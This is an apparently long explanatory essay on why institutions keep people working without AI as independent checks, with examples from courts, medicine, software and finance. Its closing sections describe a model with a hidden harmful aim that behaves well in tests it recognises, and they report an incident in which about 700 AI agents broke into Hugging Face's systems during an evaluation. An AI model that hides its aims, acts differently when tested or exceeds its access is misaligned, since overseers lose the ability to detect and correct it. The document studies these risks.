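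Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. For a judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year, that cuts the time per case from about 4 hours to 2.7. If AI saves more than 1.3 hours of clerical work per case, the judge has more time to think about each one. If it saves less, the judge must spend less time reading and checking.

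Some Shenzhen judges still don't use the system, particularly those who handle small-loan disputes, because these cases seldom need complicated reasoning. Many of the non-users therefore work on cases where an independent view matters least.

The Supreme People's Court has built the Shenzhen system's functions into its national case-handling platform, with pilots in 23 courts before a full rollout. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the platform also allows supervision of every case from start to finish. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) reports that the court has had its own legal language model, Faxin, since November 2024. If trial and appeal courts throughout the country came to rely on one model, a misreading of the law could pass both levels. A shared model would also let the Supreme People's Court correct a known fault everywhere at once.

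In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court was consulting on new rules for AI-assisted trials. Its announcement, *Judge-Led, Technology-Assisted, Higher Quality and Efficiency* (2026), reports that participants agreed judges must lead and courts must not pursue efficiency alone. Some expected a shared system to give people in different regions equally good judgments. One said it raised new questions about how to train younger staff.

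### When prosecutors and judges use the same tools

Data from Shanghai's prosecutors offer a rare look at how AI affects agreement between prosecutors and the judges who are supposed to check them. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI, compared with 65.6% of those made without it, according to researchers writing for the European Chinese Law Research Hub.

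AI may have helped prosecutors make better recommendations, or they may have used it on easier cases. Judges might also agree more often because their own software gives similar answers. According to the Blavatnik survey, one Shanghai tool, the 206 System, produces sentencing recommendations for both judges and prosecutors. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could ask judges who aren't using AI to assess recommendations made with and without AI, without telling them which are which.

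### Do lawyers elsewhere have to use AI?

Outside China, pressure on lawyers to use AI comes mainly from their firms and clients. In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths offered to add £1 million to its staff's bonus pool if they made a million requests to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a year. Staff can meet such a target without using AI for legal research.

Many lawyers also use AI without any such reward. Caixin's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) reports that 93% of lawyers and trainees use it, commonly to draft emails, memos and contracts or to summarise files. Many of them may still read the important cases without it.

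American lawyers also have a professional duty of competence. Since 2012, the American Bar Association has advised in the commentary on its model rules that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. In 2024 it applied this duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers who use a tool need a reasonable understanding of what it can do and must check its output as closely as the task requires. The association didn't require lawyers to use AI, but it recognised that they might eventually be unable to do some tasks competently without it.

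For now, lawyers have a duty only to understand AI. A duty to use it could affect independent checks more than any single firm's policy does, because it would apply to lawyers on both sides of a case. Clients could have a similar effect without a new rule by refusing to pay for ten hours of research that AI can do in one.

Other rules require lawyers to check what AI produces. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 requiring anyone who uses AI for court filings to verify the citations, disclose the AI use and remain responsible for the result. Disclosure also helps a judge decide how much weight to give to agreement between two lawyers.

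*JudgeGPT* (2026), an American law-review article, describes how courts outside China are using AI too. Guidance for judges in England and Wales allows AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using it for research that the judge can't verify independently. The guidance holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue and doesn't require them to use AI.

### Who catches invented citations?

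Language models sometimes invent court cases or quotations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions that deal with such fabrications, and by the end of 2025 it held more than 500. The database can't include fabrications that nobody noticed.

The best-known example is a 2023 lawsuit in New York against the airline Avianca. The airline's lawyers couldn't find several of the cases that the passenger's lawyers had cited, because ChatGPT had made them up. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. Searching a legal database provided the independent check that asking the same model again could not.

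In mid-2025, two federal judges issued rulings that contained similar errors. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey ruled in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that the errors included misquotations and references to people unconnected to the case.

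Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In the New Jersey case, the defendants' lawyers sent Judge Neals a letter on 22 July, which Senator Grassley, who investigated both rulings, cites in his own letter to Neals. Opposing parties can therefore catch a court's AI errors as well as each other's.

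It is unclear from the published accounts whether these lawyers worked without AI. That may not matter for an invented quotation, because a lawyer who found the original case with an AI search tool and read the passage would catch the error as surely as one who had never used AI. These incidents are evidence for the value of checking original documents, but not for any special value in having lawyers who don't use AI.

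Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that, according to both judges, the rulings hadn't gone through their chambers' usual review. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on Wingate's order, and an intern had used ChatGPT on Neals's. Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025) reports that Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. This double reading will work if the second clerk opens the cited cases instead of asking a chatbot about them.

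### A wrong reading of a real case

Invented citations are an easy test of the legal system's checks, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists. A misreading is much harder to catch, because the case is real, the quotation is accurate, and only someone who knows the law well can tell that the case doesn't support the argument. If several models misread a case in the same way, a lawyer who compares their answers will feel more confident in the error. On the Colombian law questions, models that got an answer wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

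Models may also share an approach to the law. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same materials that human judges had used to decide a case in earlier experiments. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges, and its decisions resembled those of law students. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that several other leading models also tended to follow the law and disregard other factors.

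A model that follows precedent closely could be a good check on a judge who has overlooked a binding case or been swayed by sympathy. But experienced judges sometimes have good reasons to hesitate to apply a precedent, such as when a strict reading leads to a result that nobody intended. If both lawyers and the clerk rely on models that nearly always apply precedent strictly, the judge may never hear the argument for an exception. The experiments can't show how often that would happen, because they measured how models decide cases, not whether lawyers who use the models overlook the same arguments.

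### Where AI adds a check

Many people go to court without a lawyer, and nobody checks the other side's arguments for them. A tenant facing eviction could ask a chatbot whether the landlord's lawyer has left out an exception or misstated a deadline. Suppose the tenant would notice one in ten such errors alone and four in ten with the chatbot. The tenant is better off even if the chatbot shares many blind spots with the lawyer's software, because the chatbot isn't replacing an independent human check.

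The Supreme People's Court plans to use its national AI platform to answer the public's legal questions, according to the Blavatnik survey. That could help people who can't afford advice, but a litigant advised by the court's own model is less likely to notice that model's mistakes. People without lawyers also risk submitting invented citations, and they account for many of the cases in Charlotin's database. They may not know how to look up a ruling, and a judge who finds a false citation may stop trusting the rest of their case.

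AI can also check work that nobody has time to read. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine Chinese prosecutors' offices tried a system that looks for possible errors in criminal judgments for prosecutors to challenge. The 206 System checks whether the required evidence is in the file, which could protect a defendant from being convicted on an incomplete investigation. A similar tool could compare every quotation in a ruling with its source, including when neither side has a lawyer.

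None of these uses requires the judge or clerk to see an AI answer before forming a view. A court could have them read the case and finish a draft without AI, then check the draft with the software, which would have caught the misquotations in Mississippi and New Jersey.

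## What can people who work without AI reveal that others cannot?

People who work without AI can give a second opinion on a single case, show by comparison whether AI helps or harms overall, and preserve a working method to fall back on. An institution doesn't need them for every kind of error, since a lawyer who opens the cited case will catch an invented quotation whether or not they use AI.

A second opinion can immediately help an individual patient or client. In one double-reading programme, one of the two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious in 23% of the cancers it found, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. A single reader would therefore have missed about 11% of them. To help in this way, someone working without AI has to examine the same case as the AI and be right where the AI is wrong.

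People who work without AI can serve as a comparison group if they handle enough cases similar to those handled with it. They don't need to see the same cases or be especially skilled. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compares 12,214 colonoscopies done with AI to 5,390 done without it. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without it, but they found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without it. If every doctor had used AI, the hospital would have had only the AI figures and couldn't have told that the tool was finding more adenomas but not more advanced ones.

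A fallback requires capacity as well as skill. Judges in Shenzhen each handled about 50% more cases in 2025 than the year before. If AI accounts for the increase, returning to the old method would leave a third of the work undone. Staff who handle 1% of cases without AI can't take over the other 99%, although they could retrain their colleagues. People may also get worse at the old method through lack of use. Sánchez calls the fall in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres an early signal, and it is a reason to test a fallback before relying on it.

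### How METR lost its comparison group

METR's second experiment with software developers is the clearest case of a comparison group disappearing without a mandate. METR published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026). The Next Web overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat its 2025 study.

The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They then recorded how long each task took. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks. METR paid the developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

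| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include the possibility of no effect. METR's main concern, however, was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

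Random assignment can't correct for this, because the developers chose their tasks before METR assigned them. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 17%.

One developer in METR's study completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR concluded that its figures probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. It believes the tools helped more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

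The lower pay probably drove some people away too, so a preference for AI wasn't the only reason. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks were a minority, but it expects the problem to grow as AI improves. Each remedy has a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay would cost more per hour. Tasks set by METR might not resemble developers' real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from choosing between tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder.

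Asking workers how much AI helps them costs less than running an experiment. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). The median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. But developers in the first experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, and the error was found only by comparing tasks done with and without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates in the survey.

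METR's experiment measured time rather than mistakes, so even a perfect version would not have shown whether developers overlook more errors when they use AI. A trial that measured this would also need volunteers willing to work without AI.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an AI tool has developed a fault, so that doctors who use it find adenomas in 22% of patients, while doctors without it would find them in 28%. (These are the two detection rates from the Polish study, used here for a different comparison.) The number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

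**n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The number 7.85 comes from the common choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The formula gives 814, and a slightly more exact version gives about 820.

If 1% of cases are AI-free, it takes about 82,000 patients to get 820 who were examined without AI. This figure is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes two groups of equal size. With 99 AI cases for every AI-free one, the detection rate with AI is known almost exactly, and about 400 AI-free cases are enough.

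| | Small clinic | National service |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies a year | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI-free colonoscopies a year, at 1% | 20 | 10,000 |
| Time to reach 820 | 41 years | 1 month |
| Time to reach 400 | 20 years | 2 weeks |

The clinic would learn nothing useful by examining only 1% of its patients without AI, since the software would change many times in the 20 years it would take to get an answer. It could examine half its patients without AI and have an answer in about ten months, or combine its results with those of other clinics. The national service could detect the fault within weeks while still using AI for nearly everyone.

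Detecting a change in a rare outcome takes far more cases. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* reports that in programmes that screen women every two years, between 0.8 and 3.0 in every 1,000 develop an interval cancer. To detect a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per 1,000, a programme would need about 141,000 women screened with AI and the same number screened without it. If only 1% of women were screened without AI, it would need to screen around 7 million in total.

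A larger population needs a smaller AI-free share. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates the best size for a group of pregnant women whose doctors would not see a computer-generated risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which reduces the risk. If this works, fewer women with high scores fall ill, and a new score based on those outcomes would wrongly rate similar women as safe. The AI-free group shows what happens when doctors decide without the score.

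For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method estimated the best group size at 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and another at 13,313. Both estimates rely partly on synthetic data. If the score's errors shrink at a typical rate as data is added, a population 100 times larger would need a group only ten times larger, so the group's share of the population would be a tenth of what it was.

The women in the group are worse off, because their doctors are more likely to give aspirin to the wrong people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can still be the more ethical choice, because otherwise the score becomes less accurate for everyone.

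### Who ends up working without AI

These calculations assume that chance decides which cases are handled without AI. But people who refuse AI are not a random sample of their profession. They may be the most experienced staff, who need help least, or people who dislike any new system. Suppose those who refuse AI would catch 80% of errors with or without it, and their colleagues would catch 70%. A simple comparison of the two groups would make AI appear to lower the share of errors caught by ten percentage points, even though it has no effect.

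Non-users may also do different work from users. The Shenzhen judges who don't use their court's AI mostly handle small-loan disputes, so comparing their error rate with their colleagues' would largely mean comparing easy cases with hard ones.

Hidden AI use makes a real difference harder to detect. If people secretly used AI on a fifth of the supposedly AI-free colonoscopies, a true difference of six percentage points would look like 4.8, and each group would need about 1,260 cases instead of 820.

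### Do non-users catch the errors that models share?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online workers on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled the work of supervising AI, such as recognising a dangerous plan or a deceptive answer. Three people answered each question under each set of conditions, and the researchers used the most common answer.

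People working without AI answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's. So people shared many of Sonnet's errors but could still have corrected more than a third of them.

When people saw a list of possible answers from Sonnet, they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions it had got wrong. With a different kind of help from Google's Gemini, people's accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In both cases, people became about two-fifths less likely to correct the model's errors, while their overall accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points.

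People's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with each other, so an unaided person was a more independent check than a second model. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere because Shi and colleagues chose questions that models often get wrong. They also didn't show that AI help caused the difference between the aided and unaided groups.

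Doctors show a similar pattern, at least with older models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30–38% of the cases a given model missed. Groups of five physicians listed it in 55–65% of those missed cases.

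A physician can help expose a model's error even when the physician is also wrong. In Zöller and colleagues' data, when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong diagnosis as their first choice. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they did so less often, and their disagreement would at least give someone a reason to look again.

Physicians added almost nothing in a test of a newer model on rare diseases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians on 40 cases. The model failed on four cases, and most physicians in both groups failed on the same four before they had any help from AI. In another 13 cases, only the model was right. Four failures are too few for a firm conclusion, and some individual physicians may have been right where most of their group was wrong. But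 someone working without AI is unlikely to solve a case that nearly everyone finds hard, and models have probably learned some misconceptions from human writing.

People may notice things that AI tends to miss, such as smaller breast cancers. In the 26 cases examined in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the median size was 9 millimetres for cancers that only the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those that only people missed.

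### What non-users read

People who never use a chatbot can still pick up a chatbot's mistakes from what they read. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was lower on government and university sites, and about 12% on the few hundred sites at the centre of the web's network of links.

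Readers often can't tell whether an article contains AI-generated text, because publications rarely disclose it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that software detected AI text in about 9% of 186,000 articles published in the summer of 2025. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found AI text in 195 of 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022, and only six of those disclosed it.

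AI-written text isn't necessarily wrong, and these figures include text that a person wrote and AI revised. The danger is that people copy an error until it looks well established. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* describes how an invented precedent could enter a law firm's collection of old briefs, where a lawyer who doesn't use AI might find it and cite it again. Haber offers a theory with examples but doesn't measure how often this happens.

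The risk depends on what a non-user works from. A radiologist looks at the image itself, and an auditor can count the stock in a warehouse. A policy analyst who relies on other people's reports has much less protection, even if they write their own without AI.

### Someone has to compare the answers

A non-user's correct answer helps only if someone compares it with the AI's and the correct answer prevails. In Shi and colleagues' study, someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time. The researchers tried many ways of choosing between people and models, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, these methods did 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

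Experts also find it hard to tell when an AI is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women in London and replaced the second human reader with AI. Pairs of specialists settled the disagreements, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed cases that both readers wanted to recall. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, but 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next one.

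The specialists had reasons to doubt the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place. The specialists also dismissed many false alarms, which raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. But whoever settles a disagreement has to do so before anyone knows the truth, which in this study took 39 months of follow-up to establish. Here the dissenting reading came from the AI, but a non-user who disagrees with an AI faces the same difficulty.

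A disagreement can be informative even when the person who raised it is overruled. In the double-reading programme described earlier, women who were cleared after the readers disagreed about their mammograms were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared. Institutions therefore have a reason to record overruled opinions.

Comparing human and AI judgments sometimes takes little time. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI picked out 1,345 mammograms for an additional human review, which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. Most reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, about a minute, so each extra cancer took roughly two hours of reading to find. Reviewing a disputed court case, by contrast, could take days.

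A hospital needs records of both its staff's and its AI's diagnoses to find out whether they fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that clinicians write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and that the hospital then count the cases that only the clinician, only the model, or both got wrong. In the paper's example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. Both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice the roughly 0.7% expected if their errors were independent.

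Even 1,000 cases are too few to show that errors are independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and they require enough data to be confident that the true figure is below that limit. At their example error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a count of shared errors for its own patients.

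### When outcomes are enough

Some errors come to light even when everyone uses AI. If an AI tool writes a faulty payroll program, staff will complain when their wages are wrong. Outcomes are a good check when they appear quickly and people can easily trace them to the decision that caused them.

In breast screening, a missed cancer can take years to come to light, and it is hard to tell whether anyone made a mistake. About one in four breast cancers among women in the British screening programme are found between screenings, which are three years apart, according to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*. These interval cancers don't prove that anyone made a mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists who looked again at the earlier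 mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers could see signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged that 17% of 46 such cancers had been missed and that 41% had not been visible.

A screening programme that uses AI for everyone could notice a rise in interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but would struggle to tell whether the cause was AI, an ageing population or a change of cameras. A group screened without AI would show whether the rise had also happened there, though the cancers would take just as long to appear. A second opinion works faster because any disagreement is visible the same day.

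For other decisions, no one may ever learn whether they were right. A bank learns which of its borrowers fail to repay, but not which of the applicants it turned away would have repaid. If a loan officer works without the bank's model and approves some applicants the model would reject, the bank can see whether they repay.

Outcomes can even seem to confirm a harmful decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

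In a hypothetical example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. Once the hospital follows the model, survival in the second group falls from 40% to 20%. The gap between the groups doubles, so the model appears better at predicting who will live longer.

A careful analyst would notice that fewer of these patients survived than the model had predicted, but might conclude that they had been sicker to begin with. If the hospital had kept treating a random selection of patients without the model, it could have compared survival among those with fast-growing tumours in the two groups after six months and found that the new policy was killing people.

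## Could an error shared by everyone lead to a catastrophe?

Most shared errors do limited harm because they affect small decisions or someone notices them in time. To cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a financial crash or worse, an error would have to affect many important decisions before anyone could correct it.

A shared error could lead to a catastrophe in four ways. Many institutions could fail at the same moment. An error could build up slowly because nothing contradicts it. AI systems could have harmful aims that nobody has detected, while everyone who might object trusts them. Or an AI service could disappear when nobody can do its work unaided. Sudden failures and lost services have fairly close precedents, and people recovered in those cases. A slow error or a hidden aim could do permanent damage, but the precedents for that are much weaker.

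### Many institutions fail at once

Institutions adopt the same or very similar models because these work well in ordinary conditions. Then something happens that the models handle badly, and all the institutions get the same bad advice. They act on it before anyone can warn the others. If each institution's reaction makes things worse for the rest, the losses multiply.

The best-known precedents come from finance. In 1998 the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $4.6 billion in four months. Hatmi blames the loss on the fund's experts all settling on the same strategies. But the fund had also borrowed heavily, and its holdings lost value when other investors with many of the same positions sold them.

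By 2008 many banks were using similar versions of a measure called Value at Risk, which estimates the most a bank could lose on all but its worst days. Suppose ten banks hold the same bond, and each sells when its model's risk estimate gets too high. That rule would be sensible if only one bank followed it. If the banks use different models, one or two sell first and the others can buy. But if they all use the same model, they all try to sell on the same day and have nobody to sell to. The price then falls further, which raises the model's risk estimate even more.

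If AI systems that trade, lend or set prices share an error, the harm could compound, because one firm's decisions affect the others through the market. A shared error in medicine could also do very great harm, but the harm wouldn't compound in this way, because a hospital that misses a tumour doesn't make the next hospital more likely to miss one.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better precedent for failure across unrelated institutions. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes. According to Communications of the ACM, hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes, and some American emergency call centres were out of action for several hours. There was no attacker. The HIPAA Journal's *CrowdStrike Confirms Root Cause of Falcon Sensor Outage* reports that the update had passed several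 levels of testing, and that customers had already used the new feature it relied on without trouble.

Like CrowdStrike's update, an AI model could pass its tests and then fail just as widely, but its failure would probably be less visible. A crashed computer is obvious, whereas a plausible but wrong dose recommended by a shared model would look normal on every screen. The harm would build up patient by patient, so doctors would have more time to react than CrowdStrike's customers did, but only if someone noticed the error.

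### How good averages can hide a joint failure

A single organisation can face the same problem as the banks in the forgery example, with fewer errors on average but more of them at once. Hatmi simulates one with 200 employees. In 92% of quarters, conditions are stable and the AI is good at most tasks. In the other 8%, a shock hits the organisation just as the AI becomes unreliable at more tasks. In the simulation, using AI cuts average errors by 38% and raises productivity by 54%, but it also raises worst-case quarterly losses by 56%.

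Managers of such an organisation could easily have no warning. If crises occur at random in 8% of quarters, there is a 51% chance of seeing none in two years and a 19% chance of seeing none in five. After a period without a crisis, a manager who judged the AI by its record would have good reason to be satisfied with it.

The simulation shows only that a shared error could lead to a catastrophe. Hatmi describes it as a stress test, not a forecast, and designed it so that the AI fails when the organisation most needs good judgment. That may be realistic, since training data from ordinary conditions includes few crises. But if the AI's bad quarters came at random, they would seldom coincide with a shock, and the worst losses would probably rise by less.

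There is better evidence that the same tool can improve work on most tasks and worsen it on others. Hatmi cites an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which AI improved the quality of their work by 40% on tasks it was good at, but lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work outside its abilities. In another study, of 1,372 people, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants followed it 79.8% of the time, and advice made them more confident whether or not it was correct. Neither study measured what happens when a whole organisation depends on the same tool in a crisis.

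Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, argues that greater reliability can make this problem worse. People check less when a system has nearly always been right, so they are more likely to miss the errors that remain. Stein offers no data on the size of this effect, which would have to be large to cancel out the benefit of a more accurate tool. If the tool makes half as many errors, people would have to miss twice the share of them for the same number to get through.

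### A slow error that nothing contradicts

A shared error can also start too small to notice. Suppose a widely used model slightly underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan. Banks make more of these loans, and as long as the economy is growing, most borrowers repay. Banks then use the records of those loans to train the next model and new staff. By the time a recession exposes the mistake, banks have years of bad loans on their books.

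Before 2008, banks relied on the same assumptions in their copulas, formulas for estimating how often many loans would fail together, and those assumptions underestimated the correlation. Few borrowers defaulted while American house prices were rising, so little in the banks' own results contradicted the assumptions. This resembles the AI case in one respect, since years of good results hid a mistake that many institutions shared. But some investors did spot the danger and bet against the mortgages, and the crash happened anyway.

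Small failures can also leave a society less able to cope with a large one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions weaken important systems until one event triggers a catastrophe. No single AI system causes it, so fixing any one of them wouldn't remove the danger.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of slow harm much further. It argues that institutions serve people because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's labour. A government that wants taxes and soldiers, for instance, has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, the need for people's labour would disappear. People would also lose much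 of their deliberate influence, since strikes and boycotts have little force when workers aren't needed and consumers have little money.

Ordinary checks and balances might not stop this. A government could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their income, but citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of that money on influencing AI laws. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could eventually lose their influence permanently, or even go extinct.

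Their closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which get much of their income from resources such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. These governments can often ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports part of the argument, but oil income doesn't always have this effect. Norway has a large oil income and has remained a democracy. Every state in history, including oil-rich dictatorships, has also needed people to staff its police and army, and those people could refuse orders.

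Officials who can refuse an order provide a check even if nobody hired them to look for mistakes. Replacing them with AI would remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who review an AI system's decisions may need more AI to understand those decisions, in which case the review wouldn't be independent either.

However, this scenario doesn't require shared errors, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Accountants who work without AI might catch a false figure, but keeping them wouldn't make a government depend on people's taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, institutions would continue to depend on them.

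### Hidden aims that everyone trusts

In the scenario that worries AI safety researchers most, training accidentally gives a model a harmful aim. The model behaves well in its developers' tests, perhaps because it can distinguish tests from real use. Institutions come to rely on it to do their work, check other AI systems and advise on whether AI is safe. When copies of the model eventually act on the harmful aim, the people who might have objected are getting their information from the same model.

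Nothing like this has happened on a large scale. The nearest precedent is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which summarises an investigation by researchers from Redwood Research and METR, reports that about 700 agents took part. They coordinated some of their work but also duplicated work and came into conflict. The incident shows that many copies of an AI can join in something their developer didn't intend, but people did discover it, and it isn't evidence that the agents had a long-standing hidden aim.

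Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment means that a model's aims conflict with what its developers intended. The conclusion is based on four kinds of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and tests of how they behave.

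On its own, each kind of evidence supports only the weaker claim that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. But if models can recognise tests, the results for both new and earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of its argument, saying that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

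Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

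The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts, but removed nothing. The review's most worrying implication is that the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared two weeks later and deals with AI that speeds up AI research. It also judged the risk of catastrophe low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

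People who work without AI would probably not detect an AI model's hidden aim. A model waiting for an opportunity to act on it may give excellent answers until then, so anyone checking its work would find nothing wrong. Non-users would matter more once something looked suspicious, because they could investigate and make decisions without relying on that model.

### A service disappears

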